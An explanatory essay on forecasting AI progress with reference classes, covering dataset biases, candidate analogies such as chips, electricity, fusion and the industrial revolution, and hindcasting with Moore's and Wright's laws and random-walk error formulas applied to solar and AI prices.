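Most cost records start late, which hides fast early progress in older technologies and makes AI look more unusual than it is. The Santa Fe database requires a price and a production figure for each product, so a product's record usually begins once somebody is selling it regularly. Lafond and colleagues cite earlier research showing that large improvements can come before much production.

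We can estimate the size of the effect for solar power. Farmer and Lafond's series begins in 1980, so its drift of −0.10 a year leaves out the first decades. To account for the roughly 2,300-fold drop in price since 1956, the drift between 1956 and 1980 must have been about −0.19 a year, nearly twice the drift in their series. This estimate is rough because the 1956 price comes from a separate source. For most older technologies, these datasets lack the early years that would make the fairest comparison with AI's short record.

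Chemicals make up 65% of the Santa Fe series, and there is no software among the 66 cost series or the 30 performance series. A forecaster who reports that AI improves 43 times as fast as the median technology is mostly comparing it with plastics, solvents and fertilizer ingredients.

Changes in quality bias the comparison in the same direction, because the AI price trend holds performance constant, unlike series such as the one for televisions. Farmer and Lafond wanted to adjust for quality but found that it would take too much work, and they say that dropping every questionable series would leave them little data.

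The database cannot include technologies that companies abandoned before they had ten years of sales. This omission biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because including them would lower the typical rate of improvement and make AI's progress look more unusual. No one has counted these abandoned technologies, so the net effect of all these biases is uncertain.

### Biases that make progress look steady

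The same missing failures make it seem that a technology that starts improving will keep improving, because every series in the Santa Fe database lasted long enough to be included.

The test for significant improvement strengthens this impression. Brazilian ethanol and geothermal electricity both became cheaper by 0.05 a year, over 25 and 26 years, but ethanol had a volatility of 0.22 and geothermal electricity only 0.02. Farmer and Lafond kept geothermal and dropped ethanol. Nine of the 13 technologies they dropped became cheaper on average, but their records were too short or too noisy, or the fall too small, to pass the test. The remaining 53 are therefore steadier than the original 66 and improved slightly faster. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half of the 53 at random changed their forecasting results little, but random removal cannot reveal a bias that all 53 share.

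Most of the chemical series stop at about the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, the year before the oil shock. Many of these chemicals are made from oil and gas, so a longer record would probably include years in which their prices rose.

Short series can also miss long pauses. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) shows 11 longer records with 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of them decades long. A 16-year series, the median length in Farmer and Lafond's data, could easily fit inside a single period of progress. The researchers identified the plateaus by eye in examples of progress stopping, so their count does not show how common plateaus are.

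Triulzi and Magee fit each trend only to record-breaking observations, which further smooths the MIT data. If the best product disappears from the market, the curve does not fall. Some series also have so few points that a long plateau may barely show. The electric motor series has 11 between 1881 and 1993, about one a decade, and a straight line fits them well whether motors improved a little every year or in a few sudden steps.

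## Deciding which technologies are comparable to AI

The Santa Fe and MIT datasets give rates for nearly a hundred technologies, but a forecaster still has to decide which of them AI resembles. Writers have mostly compared AI with information technologies, with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, with ambitious research goals such as fusion power, or with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts, partly because they are used to answer different questions.

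### Information technologies

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor at Google, is the best-known advocate of forecasting AI from chips. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) outlines his argument. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off. But a new technology then replaces it, builds on it and follows a steeper curve, so progress as a whole stays exponential. On this basis he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021).

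On this view, AI should go on improving by a roughly constant factor each year, but the reference class does not determine that factor. AI prices have fallen about five times as fast as prices in the median hardware series. A forecaster could assume that AI will keep its own rate, using hardware only as evidence that the rate stays constant, or could expect AI to slow to the hardware rate. After five years, prices would be about 370,000 times lower at AI's own rate and 11 times lower at the hardware rate.

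Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the whole process is a single S-curve and that the present may be near its middle. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curve will level off. That is hard to predict, as Modis's own record shows. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. (Modis had called his forecast notional.)

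Economists have a more troublesome objection. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Fisher and Severini cite, that research productivity may halve about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow about 5% a year, to keep technology improving at the same rate. On this view, chips improved exponentially because the effort behind them grew exponentially, and AI will do the same only as long as its developers can keep adding researchers, computation and money.

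### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology starts with much room for improvement and ends up in wide use, with many applications and large effects on other industries. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) takes this definition from economic history and gives steam engines, electric motors and computers as examples. How fast such a technology improves is a separate question from how fast people adopt it, and a forecaster who confuses the two can draw the wrong lesson from either.

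Slow improvement explains much of the slow adoption of steam power. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. According to the newsletter Roots of Progress (2024), factories took more than fifty years to adopt engines widely, and steamships and locomotives took about a hundred. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suits a pump but not a mill, and it burned so much coal that it paid only where coal was cheap. James Watt's engine was much better on both counts but still too heavy for a locomotive. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, so farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen and had to wait for the internal combustion engine.

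Electric motors worked well long before they changed factories much. Factories gained little from replacing a big steam engine with a big motor. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building around the flow of work, which often amounted to building a new factory. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took roughly forty years for motors to supply half of that power. Both figures come from Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of work by the economic historian Paul David.

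Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because each advance has to pass through four stages: developers improve the models, companies build products with them, individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt.

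AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI will spread slowly. A later guide in the newsletter of the same name says AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. The evidence concerns how much people use AI rather than how many have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

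Whether an AI timeline should account for adoption depends on the definition of AGI. In 2018 OpenAI defined it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this describes the state of the world as much as the machine. However capable AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job if society does not let it run trials on patients. A forecaster who uses OpenAI's definition therefore needs data on adoption, while one who asks only what AI could do if allowed can mostly ignore it.

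The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast progress. Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed to fields such as medicine and criminal justice, where institutions still make most of their predictions about people with decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project argues that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious. It cites studies in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures count users, though, and don't measure how much they rely on AI. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

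The group's main objection is that AI companies need nobody's permission to use their own models for research, and if AI speeds up the research that improves AI, its abilities could soon outgrow any comparison with electricity. In 2025 the group expected this loop to start within two to ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a better model does not remove obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation or the need for experiments on people. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but in September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near that point. Leading AI companies have since handed most of their coding to AI, so this part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case now looks weaker than their evidence on adoption.

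*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI belongs with past technologies. The objection is fair, because most technologies have gradual effects at first, so seeing them in AI hardly narrows down the class. The journalist Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, and according to Kapoor and Narayanan he accepts the comparison for jobs but not for dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue differently about jobs and dangers, since an attacker who misuses AI does not have to wait for any organization to adapt. AI can therefore be comparable to electricity for one question but not for another.

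### Ambitious research goals

Fusion power is the usual example of a goal that scientists have pursued for decades without reaching it. In 1958 the British physicist John Cockcroft announced that his team had achieved controlled fusion in a machine called Zeta, and predicted commercial fusion power in two decades. Months later he had to admit the observation was a mistake, and nobody sells fusion electricity yet.

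Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* describes forecasts that place AGI in a reference class of human achievements, such as Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson used this class to estimate the probability of AGI arriving in each year, and also used mathematical conjectures as a class. The comparison directly addresses when AGI might arrive, and suggests that it has a fairly small chance of arriving in any given year and may take much longer than its researchers expect.

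It is much less clear which projects belong in the class. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, while Japan's Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers failed. For the Moon landing, engineers already understood rockets and mostly had to make them bigger, whereas fusion researchers faced physical problems that nobody had solved. People who think AI mainly needs more computation will compare it with the Moon landing, and people who think it lacks some essential idea will compare it with fusion. Forecasters have to take a side in that disagreement before choosing the projects, so they cannot use the class to settle it.

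Unlike fusion developers, AI developers have also sold useful products along the way. A fusion reactor that produces less energy than it consumes earns nothing, but revenue from a language model that falls far short of AGI can fund the next model.

### Economy-wide growth transitions

The largest-scale comparison is with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put these in their own class because they changed the course of human life in a way that electricity alone did not. Their chart of world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years shows the lines bending sharply upward at the industrial revolution.

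The economist Robin Hanson fitted the long history of world output with three modes of growth, hunting, farming and industry, each more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. He took the pattern as weak evidence that a fourth mode could appear within a century and double the world economy in days. Roots of Progress draws a far milder forecast from the same history. Yearly growth was hundredths of a percent in the stone age, fractions of a percent under farming and a few percent under industry, so the newsletter describes sustained double-digit growth with AI as plausible. At 10% a year, an economy doubles in about seven years. Its guess is that the transition will take decades, since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries.

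Two past transitions are too few to distinguish between a doubling in seven years and a doubling in a week. A longer series does not guarantee a better forecast. Fisher and Severini report that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal mining in the 1900s and predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

### The dispute over the outside view

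Hanson debated the future of AI with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson preferred to rely on patterns that had held in many past cases. Yudkowsky thought a machine able to improve itself would be too different from earlier inventions for those patterns to apply, so forecasters would have to reason about how it works.

*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) proposes that people stop using the phrase. Kokotajlo had noticed people using it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, or dismissing whatever sounded like science fiction. He felt that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that the shared name gave weaker methods the credibility that reference class forecasting had earned from data. He credits Yudkowsky with the point that a true reference class needs a large sample and a close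 similarity to the new case. Anything less is an analogy, which may still be useful but deserves less trust. One commenter agreed, and thought that calling Hanson's growth model an outside view overstated the strength of the reasoning behind it.

A reviewer of Kokotajlo's post rejected his proposal to stop using the term "outside view", arguing that people also misuse the word "truth" and nobody proposes to give that up. The reviewer wanted people to ask what a speaker means by the term and to say something more specific when they can. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his stronger proposal. The difference is small for a forecaster, since under either approach she would name the reference class and list its cases.

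The AI Futures Project defends extrapolation with an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the rapid spread of the virus in Wuhan, from "base-raters", who trusted that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. The growthers were right, but this is a single case picked after the event, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. The base-raters may also have chosen a poor reference class. Past outbreaks of contagious viruses that had already spread beyond containment would have given a much more worrying base rate than the general slowness of change.

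Fisher and Severini think that forecasters disagree about AGI mostly because they have different views of history, and only secondarily because they know different things about the technology. They identify three questions that every forecast has to answer, at least implicitly:

1. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would people recognize it?
2. How far back, and how far ahead, does it make sense to look?
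3. Will new ideas keep overcoming the obstacles to progress, or will the obstacles multiply faster?

Kurzweil starts his trend at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu limits his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. They would choose different reference classes even if they agreed about every existing AI system. Fisher and Severini hold that no scientific proof can settle such choices. Their view is more convincing for forecasts about 2075 than for forecasts about 2028, because people who disagree about the price of AI two years from now can wait and see who was right.

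### Five tests of a reference class

A forecaster can check a proposed class with five tests before looking at what it predicts.

1. The past cases should answer the same kind of question, whether it concerns a rate, an arrival or the spread of a technology.
2. The cases should have improved for similar reasons.
3. Their inputs, such as money, researchers and production, should have grown at a similar speed.
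4. There should be enough cases to show how much outcomes vary.
5. The forecaster should fix the rule for membership before seeing the outcomes. A class of "technologies that took off" will always predict that the next one takes off.

Wright's law gives a rough way to apply the test on inputs. Suppose cumulative production grows tenfold a year, as it might for a new technology in an investment boom. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, as Wright found for aircraft, the product becomes 52% cheaper each year, a fall of 0.74 in natural logs (0.32 × 2.30). That is less than a third of the 2.57 recorded for AI. Faster growth in inputs could explain part of AI's lead over older technologies, but the rest would require a saving of more than 20% per doubling.

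| Class | Same question? | Similar reasons for improving? | Similar growth in inputs? | Enough cases? | Membership fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technologies | Yes, for rates | Partly. AI runs on chips, but better algorithms also cut its cost | No. AI's have grown faster | Barely. Four related hardware series | Doubtful. Chips are famous because they improved fast |
| General-purpose technologies | Yes, for spread | Partly. Organizations must adapt, but people already own the devices | Unclear | Barely. Eight on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's list | No. Wide use is part of the definition |
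| Ambitious research goals | Yes, for arrival | Disputed. It depends on whether AI lacks ideas or only scale | Mostly no | Possibly dozens | Possible, if the list includes failures |
| Growth transitions | Only if AGI means an economic change | Unclear | Unclear | No. Two | No. Faster growth is what defines them |

General-purpose technologies do badly on the last test because a technology qualifies only once it has come into wide use. The class leaves out technologies that looked as promising as electricity but never caught on, so the forty years to wide use describes only the successes. The history of steam and electricity therefore probably makes wide adoption look more certain than it is.

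The tests do not identify a single best reference class. Information technologies pass the first test for forecasting a future price and research goals pass it for forecasting the date of AGI, so the choice between them depends on the forecaster's question. The result of the test on reasons for improving depends on whether AI needs new ideas, which is disputed. If AI comes to do most of the research that improves it, none of the four classes contains a similar case.

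Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that catastrophic risk has no useful reference class and that probabilities of it are only personal judgments. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war is much the same. The base rate is one nuclear conflict in 80 years, and on the forecasting site Metaculus the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. People still find such forecasts worth making, but with only one past case, the forecasts depend mostly on judgment.

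### Narrow classes and pooled classes

A forecaster who settles on information technologies still has to decide whether to use only the four hardware series in Farmer and Lafond's data or pool them with the other 62. The hardware series are more similar to AI, but four cases show very little of the range of possible outcomes.

The fewer cases a reference class has, the less it limits where a new case will fall. If a new case comes from the same source as *n* earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it falls outside their range is 2/(*n* + 1). That chance is 3% with 66 cases and 40% with four. With only two growth transitions, the farming and industrial revolutions, it is 67%, so a forecast that AI will fall between them would be wrong two times out of three, even if AI belonged in the same class.

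The same rule can test whether AI belongs in a class. AI's rate of 2.57 is higher than all 66 rates in the pooled data, and an ordinary member of the class would rank that high only once in 67 times. AI's rate is also higher than those of the four hardware series, but that would happen once in five times. AI seems to fit better with hardware, partly because a test against only four series can hardly exclude anything. The test is also biased toward excluding AI, since AI's short record covers years when many technologies improve fastest, and people study AI because it is improving so fast.

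The trade-off between similarity and noise has a standard formula. If the average of a class differs from the new technology's expected rate by *b*, and rates within the class have a standard deviation of *s*, then

expected squared error = b² + s²/n

In an invented case where *s* is 0.3, a narrow class of four technologies with the right average (*b* = 0) has a typical error of 0.15. A pooled class of 64 whose average is off by 0.1 has a typical error of 0.11, so it is more accurate even though it is less similar to AI. If the pooled average is off by 0.2, its typical error rises to 0.20 and the narrow class is more accurate. Nobody knows *b* in advance, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the same arguments about similarity that made the class hard to choose.

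Statisticians often compromise with partial pooling, which uses a weighted average of the narrow class and the larger pool. The weight on the narrow class is

t² / (t² + s²/n)

where *t* is the typical difference between the true averages of such classes. With *t* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.3, a narrow class of four gets 64% of the weight, and a class of 16 would get 88%. Related cases count for less than their number suggests. If the four hardware series, which overlap, hold only as much information as two independent ones, their weight drops to 47%.

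## Testing extrapolation on past technologies

Forecasting with a rate taken from past data assumes that technologies roughly keep their past rates of change. Farmer and Lafond imagine a sceptic who asks whether, over the next 20 years, coal might become dramatically cheaper while solar power becomes more expensive again. Hindcasting on old price records can answer part of this question. Researchers pick a past year, make forecasts using only the data available then, and score them against what happened.

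### A hindcast in numbers

Suppose a product cost $100, $90, $84, $72, $66, $60, $57 and $50 in eight successive years. A hindcast in Farmer and Lafond's style goes like this:

1. Stand in year 6 and ignore the last two prices.
2. Estimate the drift from the six prices that remain. They contain five yearly changes, which together take the price from $100 to $60, so the drift is ln(0.60)/5, or −0.102 a year.
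3. Continue at that rate from the latest price. This gives $54.17 for year 7 and $48.91 for year 8.
4. Subtract the logarithm of each forecast from the logarithm of the real price. The errors are +0.05 and +0.02. A positive error means that the price fell less than forecast.
5. Move to year 7, drop the oldest price and start again. The drift is now −0.091, the forecast for year 8 is $52.02, and the error is −0.04.

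Eight years of data yield three forecasts. Logarithmic errors are the same size whether a forecast is half or double the real price. They also have no unit, so researchers can pool errors for milk with errors for memory chips.

Technologies with long records supply most of the forecasts. A 16-year series yields 55, while the 79-year series for American milk yields 2,701, about a third of the 8,212 that Farmer and Lafond could make. They kept only forecasts up to 20 years ahead, which left 6,391, and found that weighting every technology equally made no real difference to the results.

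### Six laws on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used hindcasting to compare six formulas for unit cost. In each formula, the logarithm of cost is a linear function of one or two variables, with production also on a logarithmic scale.

| Law | Cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | time |
| Wright | cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the year before |
| Goddard | annual production |
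| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | annual production, and cumulative production up to the year before |
| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production |

Goddard's law attributes lower unit costs to economies of scale. A bigger factory makes each unit more cheaply, regardless of how many units have been made before. Laws based on production predict cost at a given level of output, so predicting cost at a given date also requires a forecast of output.

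For every technology and every starting year, Nagy and colleagues fitted each law to all the earlier data and forecast all the later years. They used the square root of the absolute error in base-10 logarithms because it grows roughly linearly with the forecast horizon.

Nordhaus's law fitted the old data well and then made large, inconsistent errors, so they dropped it. This is overfitting. If production grows steadily, time and cumulative production rise together, and a regression can hardly tell how much of the fall in cost to credit to each. A small change in the data then shifts the credit from one to the other and sends the forecast somewhere else. (It is also why a good fit to the past is poor evidence for a formula.)

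The other five laws produced 7,549 errors each, or 37,745 in total. The root error started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the law, and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 with each year of the forecast. Converted back into prices, the midpoints of these ranges mean that a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty.

Wright's law made the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law, which was only borderline significantly worse at long horizons. Goddard's law was significantly worse at short horizons, and the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was worse at long ones, probably because it has an extra parameter. Goddard's law still came close enough to suggest that economies of scale explain much of the fall in costs. A better test of this would use technologies whose annual output fell, but the database has hardly any.

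### Why Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tie

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast when cumulative production grows exponentially. Wright's exponent *w* should then equal the yearly rate of improvement divided by the yearly growth rate of cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues measured the three quantities separately for each of their 62 technologies and found that *w* closely matched this ratio. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

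Lafond and colleagues worked out why it grows so smoothly. A running total averages good years with bad ones. If annual production grows at rate *g* with volatility σ, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately

σ · √tanh(g/2)

If annual production grows by 10% a year with a volatility of 0.20, the volatility of cumulative production is 0.045. In the data, primary aluminium has a volatility of 0.26 for annual production and 0.04 for cumulative production. A series that smooth is hard to distinguish from a time trend.

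So the near tie does not show whether costs fall by themselves or because of production. To tell, Nagy and colleagues would have needed more technologies whose production sped up or slowed down sharply.

AI might let us tell the two laws apart sooner than most technologies have. Cumulative output smooths out yearly changes less when growth is very fast. If output grows tenfold a year, the latest year accounts for 90% of everything ever produced, so a year of weak output affects the running total almost immediately.

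### Technologies differ more than laws do

Nagy and colleagues also estimated how far each technology's error departs from the average. Both the starting error and its growth rate varied close to ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The starting error varied by about 0.27 between technologies and 0.03 between laws, and the growth rate varied by 0.033 between technologies and 0.004 between laws.

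If only the starting error varies, a ten-year price forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.50 with the best law and 1.59 with the worst. The factor ranges from about 1.3 for the most predictable technology to about 2.3 for the least predictable. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the most predictable.

The choice of formula therefore matters less than its share of the literature suggests, at least among formulas this simple. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a similar result in which all the models gave acceptable forecasts and none was best on every dataset. Choosing between Moore's and Wright's laws can't help a forecaster with the most important question about AI, which is whether it will turn out to be more like beer or more like DNA sequencing, the technology with the most erratic cost record in Farmer and Lafond's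 data.

### Cost as a random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line through the whole record and used it to make their forecasts. The problem with this method is that when the latest price is above the line, it forecasts an immediate drop back to the line. For example, material costs had pushed up solar prices before the data ended in 2009, so the method forecast a sharp drop for the following year.

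Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead. In their model, called a random walk with drift,

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

Here μ is the drift and *K*, the volatility, is the standard deviation of the noise. A shock permanently changes the price, and later changes start from the new level. They found this model more accurate on average than the fitted line, especially at short horizons. Nagy and colleagues had considered the same model but kept the fitted line, partly because its errors were more stable.

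The model gives a formula for the expected size of forecast errors. Let *m* be the number of past yearly changes in the record (earlier sections used *m* for the rate in Moore's law), and let τ be the forecast horizon in years.

1. Over τ years, the logarithm of cost changes by μτ plus the sum of τ random shocks.
2. The forecaster does not know μ and uses the average of the last *m* changes, written μ̂. The forecast change is μ̂τ.
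3. The error is therefore τ(μ − μ̂) plus the sum of the τ shocks.
4. Each shock has variance *K*², so τ independent shocks have variance τK².
5. The average of *m* changes has variance K²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m.
6. Past shocks caused the misjudged drift and future shocks have not happened yet, so the two parts are independent and their variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m).

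The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes. Dividing the error by the estimate K̂ gives

expected value of (error / K̂)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, and more past data does not reduce it. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, and it grows as the forecast extends further ahead. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so new shocks are the main source of forecast error until the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, after which the main source is error in the drift.

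The formula includes the fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) because a few changes can vary unusually little by chance, which makes the estimated volatility too small and the error divided by it too large. The fraction is 2 for five changes and 1.07 for 33. For three changes its denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined.

The right-hand side contains neither the drift nor the volatility of the technology. Errors for polystyrene and transistors should follow the same curve after dividing each by its own volatility, so Farmer and Lafond can pool 53 technologies. Their use of this reference class is unusual because they estimate the rate for their solar price forecast from solar prices alone and use the other technologies to check whether the error bars have the right width.

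### What the hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data (*m* = 5). The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts.

The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but the shocks appear to be autocorrelated. If a price falls unusually fast in one year, it tends to fall faster than average in the next year too. Some of this autocorrelation could be an artefact, since most of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging creates autocorrelation even when the underlying price follows a pure random walk.

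To allow for it, they let each year's noise consist of a new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous one. For long horizons and long records, this multiplies the expected squared error by about

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

With the chosen value, θ = 0.63, the squared error is 1.9 times as large and the error about 1.4 times as large.

They chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduced the size of the observed errors, so the agreement in size is not independent confirmation. The agreement in shape is better evidence, because a single value of θ had to fit the errors at 20 different horizons. They also simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, and hindcast those. The real distribution of errors was typical of the simulations with θ = 0.63 and very unlikely among those with θ = 0.25.

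Farmer and Lafond chose an autocorrelation of 0.63 because it matched their forecast errors, but measuring autocorrelation directly in the price records gave roughly 0.25. They point out, correctly, that such short series give poor estimates. The gap could also mean that the drift changes over time, since that would inflate the errors. They acknowledge clear breaks in trend in some of the series, and these breaks contribute to the observed errors. Lafond and colleagues, working with Wright's law, found that the best-matching value changed with the length of the record and the longest horizon, and took this as a sign that the model is missing something. A forecaster can use 0.63 to get error bars of about the right width without assuming that it measures a real property of the data.

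Forecast errors shrank as the record grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as expected if the drift were constant, so Farmer and Lafond recommend using all the available data. They found little evidence that extreme shocks were more common than under a normal distribution. At horizons beyond 11 years, technologies tended to improve more slowly than forecast, although few series are long enough to test this.

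That last bias may be larger in reality, because the test for significant improvement removed technologies such as nuclear power. Someone forecasting in the early years of nuclear power would have had to include it.

Farmer is an author of all three of these studies, and they share most of their data. Lafond (2025), who is also in the INET Oxford group, reviews its decade of research on such models in *Forecasting technological progress*. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), who are outside the group, found in *Beyond S-curves* that a simple time-series model did about as well as S-curves, and they recommended using it instead.

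### Solar modules ten years ahead

The solar record to 2013 has 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. For a ten-year forecast, leaving out autocorrelation:

τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/33 = 13.0

standard error = 0.15 · √13.0 = 0.54

The central forecast is that the logarithm of the price falls by 1.0, which takes the price from $0.82 a watt to about $0.30. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way. The exact multiplier, 2.04 for 33 changes, comes from Student's *t* distribution. That distribution already allows for the uncertainty in the volatility, so the fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) is not applied again. The range runs from about one-eighth of the 2013 price to 11% above it.

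If the same drift and volatility were estimated from only five changes, the term for error in the drift estimate would rise from 3 to 20, and the multiplier would rise to 2.78.

| Yearly changes in the record | θ | Standard error | 95% range, as a multiple of the 2013 price | Chance that the price has risen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.12 to 1.11 | 4% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.04 to 3.6 | 15% |
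| 33 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.08 to 1.62 | 9% |

With the short record, the forecaster can't say much more than that the price will be somewhere between a 27th of its present level and nearly four times as high. The last row has the autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond used in their own forecast. On that basis they put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. (A row with both five changes and autocorrelation would be wider still, but their formula is unreliable for so short a record.)

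The same method gives the chance that one technology becomes cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond compare solar modules with a hypothetical rival that costs a third as much in 2013 and has no price trend. The central forecasts cross after about 11 years (ln 3 / 0.10 ≈ 11). If the rival's price stays constant, the chance that solar is cheaper is about 10% after 5 years, 50% after 11 and 78% after 20. The earlier estimates of when AI's cost for a task would fall to a person's also divided a price gap by a yearly rate, so they give only the year when the chance reaches 50%.

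### Adding production to the forecast

Lafond and colleagues did the same for Wright's law. They related each year's change in the logarithm of cost to that year's change in the logarithm of cumulative production, and derived the expected squared error:

σ² · (τ + F²/P)

Here σ is the volatility that production does not explain, *F* is the total log growth of cumulative production over the forecast, and *P* is the sum of its squared past yearly growth rates. If production grows at a constant rate throughout, F²/P becomes τ²/m and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Past ups and downs in growth make *P* larger and the forecast better, because they show how costs respond to production. If production is about to grow twice as fast as it did in the past, F²/P is four times as large, so forecasts from Wright's law are less certain during a boom, when they seem most useful.

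They tested it on 51 technologies, again with five yearly changes. When Moore's law gave too high a forecast, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where there are few forecasts. It also had an advantage because the hindcasts used actual future production, which real forecasters don't know.

Moore's law and Wright's law give almost the same rate of cost decline for solar modules. With a longer record of 41 years, the drift under Moore's law is −0.1213 a year. Under Wright's law, costs fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, which gives a drift of −0.1209 a year if production keeps growing at its past rate.

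Some studies have not found a near tie. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which Wright's law was vastly better. They also cite 2016 work by Magee and others that points the other way, because costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

Using Wright's law to forecast the price on a given date also requires a forecast of production, which is itself uncertain. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast with 90% probability that solar panels will generate between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2050, a 16-fold range. If cumulative production varied by the same factor, the solar exponent of 0.38 would make modules almost three times as expensive at the bottom of the range as at the top, even with no uncertainty about the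 exponent.

### Applying the formula to AI prices

The price of a fixed AI score has a drift of about −2.57 a year. To put a range around a forecast, a forecaster also needs its volatility, and one shortcut is the pattern that Farmer and Lafond found across their 53 technologies:

volatility = 0.02 − 0.76 · drift

The line relating volatility to speed of improvement fits Farmer and Lafond's data well (R² = 0.87). They know of no reason to have expected this relationship, but suggest that faster progress may amplify fluctuations or that investors trade risk against return. Because volatility is roughly proportional to speed, the uncertainty of fast and slow technologies looks similar when measured in years of progress. For a fast technology on the line, a ten-year forecast based on 33 yearly changes has a standard error of about 2.9 years of progress, whether the technology improves by 30%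 or 50% a year.

For AI, the line gives a volatility of 1.97. But the fastest technology behind it is DNA sequencing, with a drift of −0.84, and AI's drift is three times that. DNA sequencing is already off the line, with a volatility of 0.83 where the line gives 0.66. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve, a power law, to the same points:

volatility = 0.51 · (−drift)^0.72

At solar's drift of −0.10, the line and the curve both give 0.10. At AI's drift, the curve gives 1.00, half the line's value, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

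With a record of three and a half years, the central three-year forecast is a price fall of about 2,200-fold. The range within one standard error is about 200-fold to 24,000-fold with the curve, and much wider with the line, at about 20-fold to 230,000-fold.

Even the form of the statistical model is doubtful here. With a volatility of 1.97, it implies that the price would rise in about one year out of ten. But the AI series tracks the lowest price at which any available AI model reaches a given score, which can't rise unless a company withdraws a model or raises its price. Such a series requires a statistical model in which progress stops and starts but never reverses.

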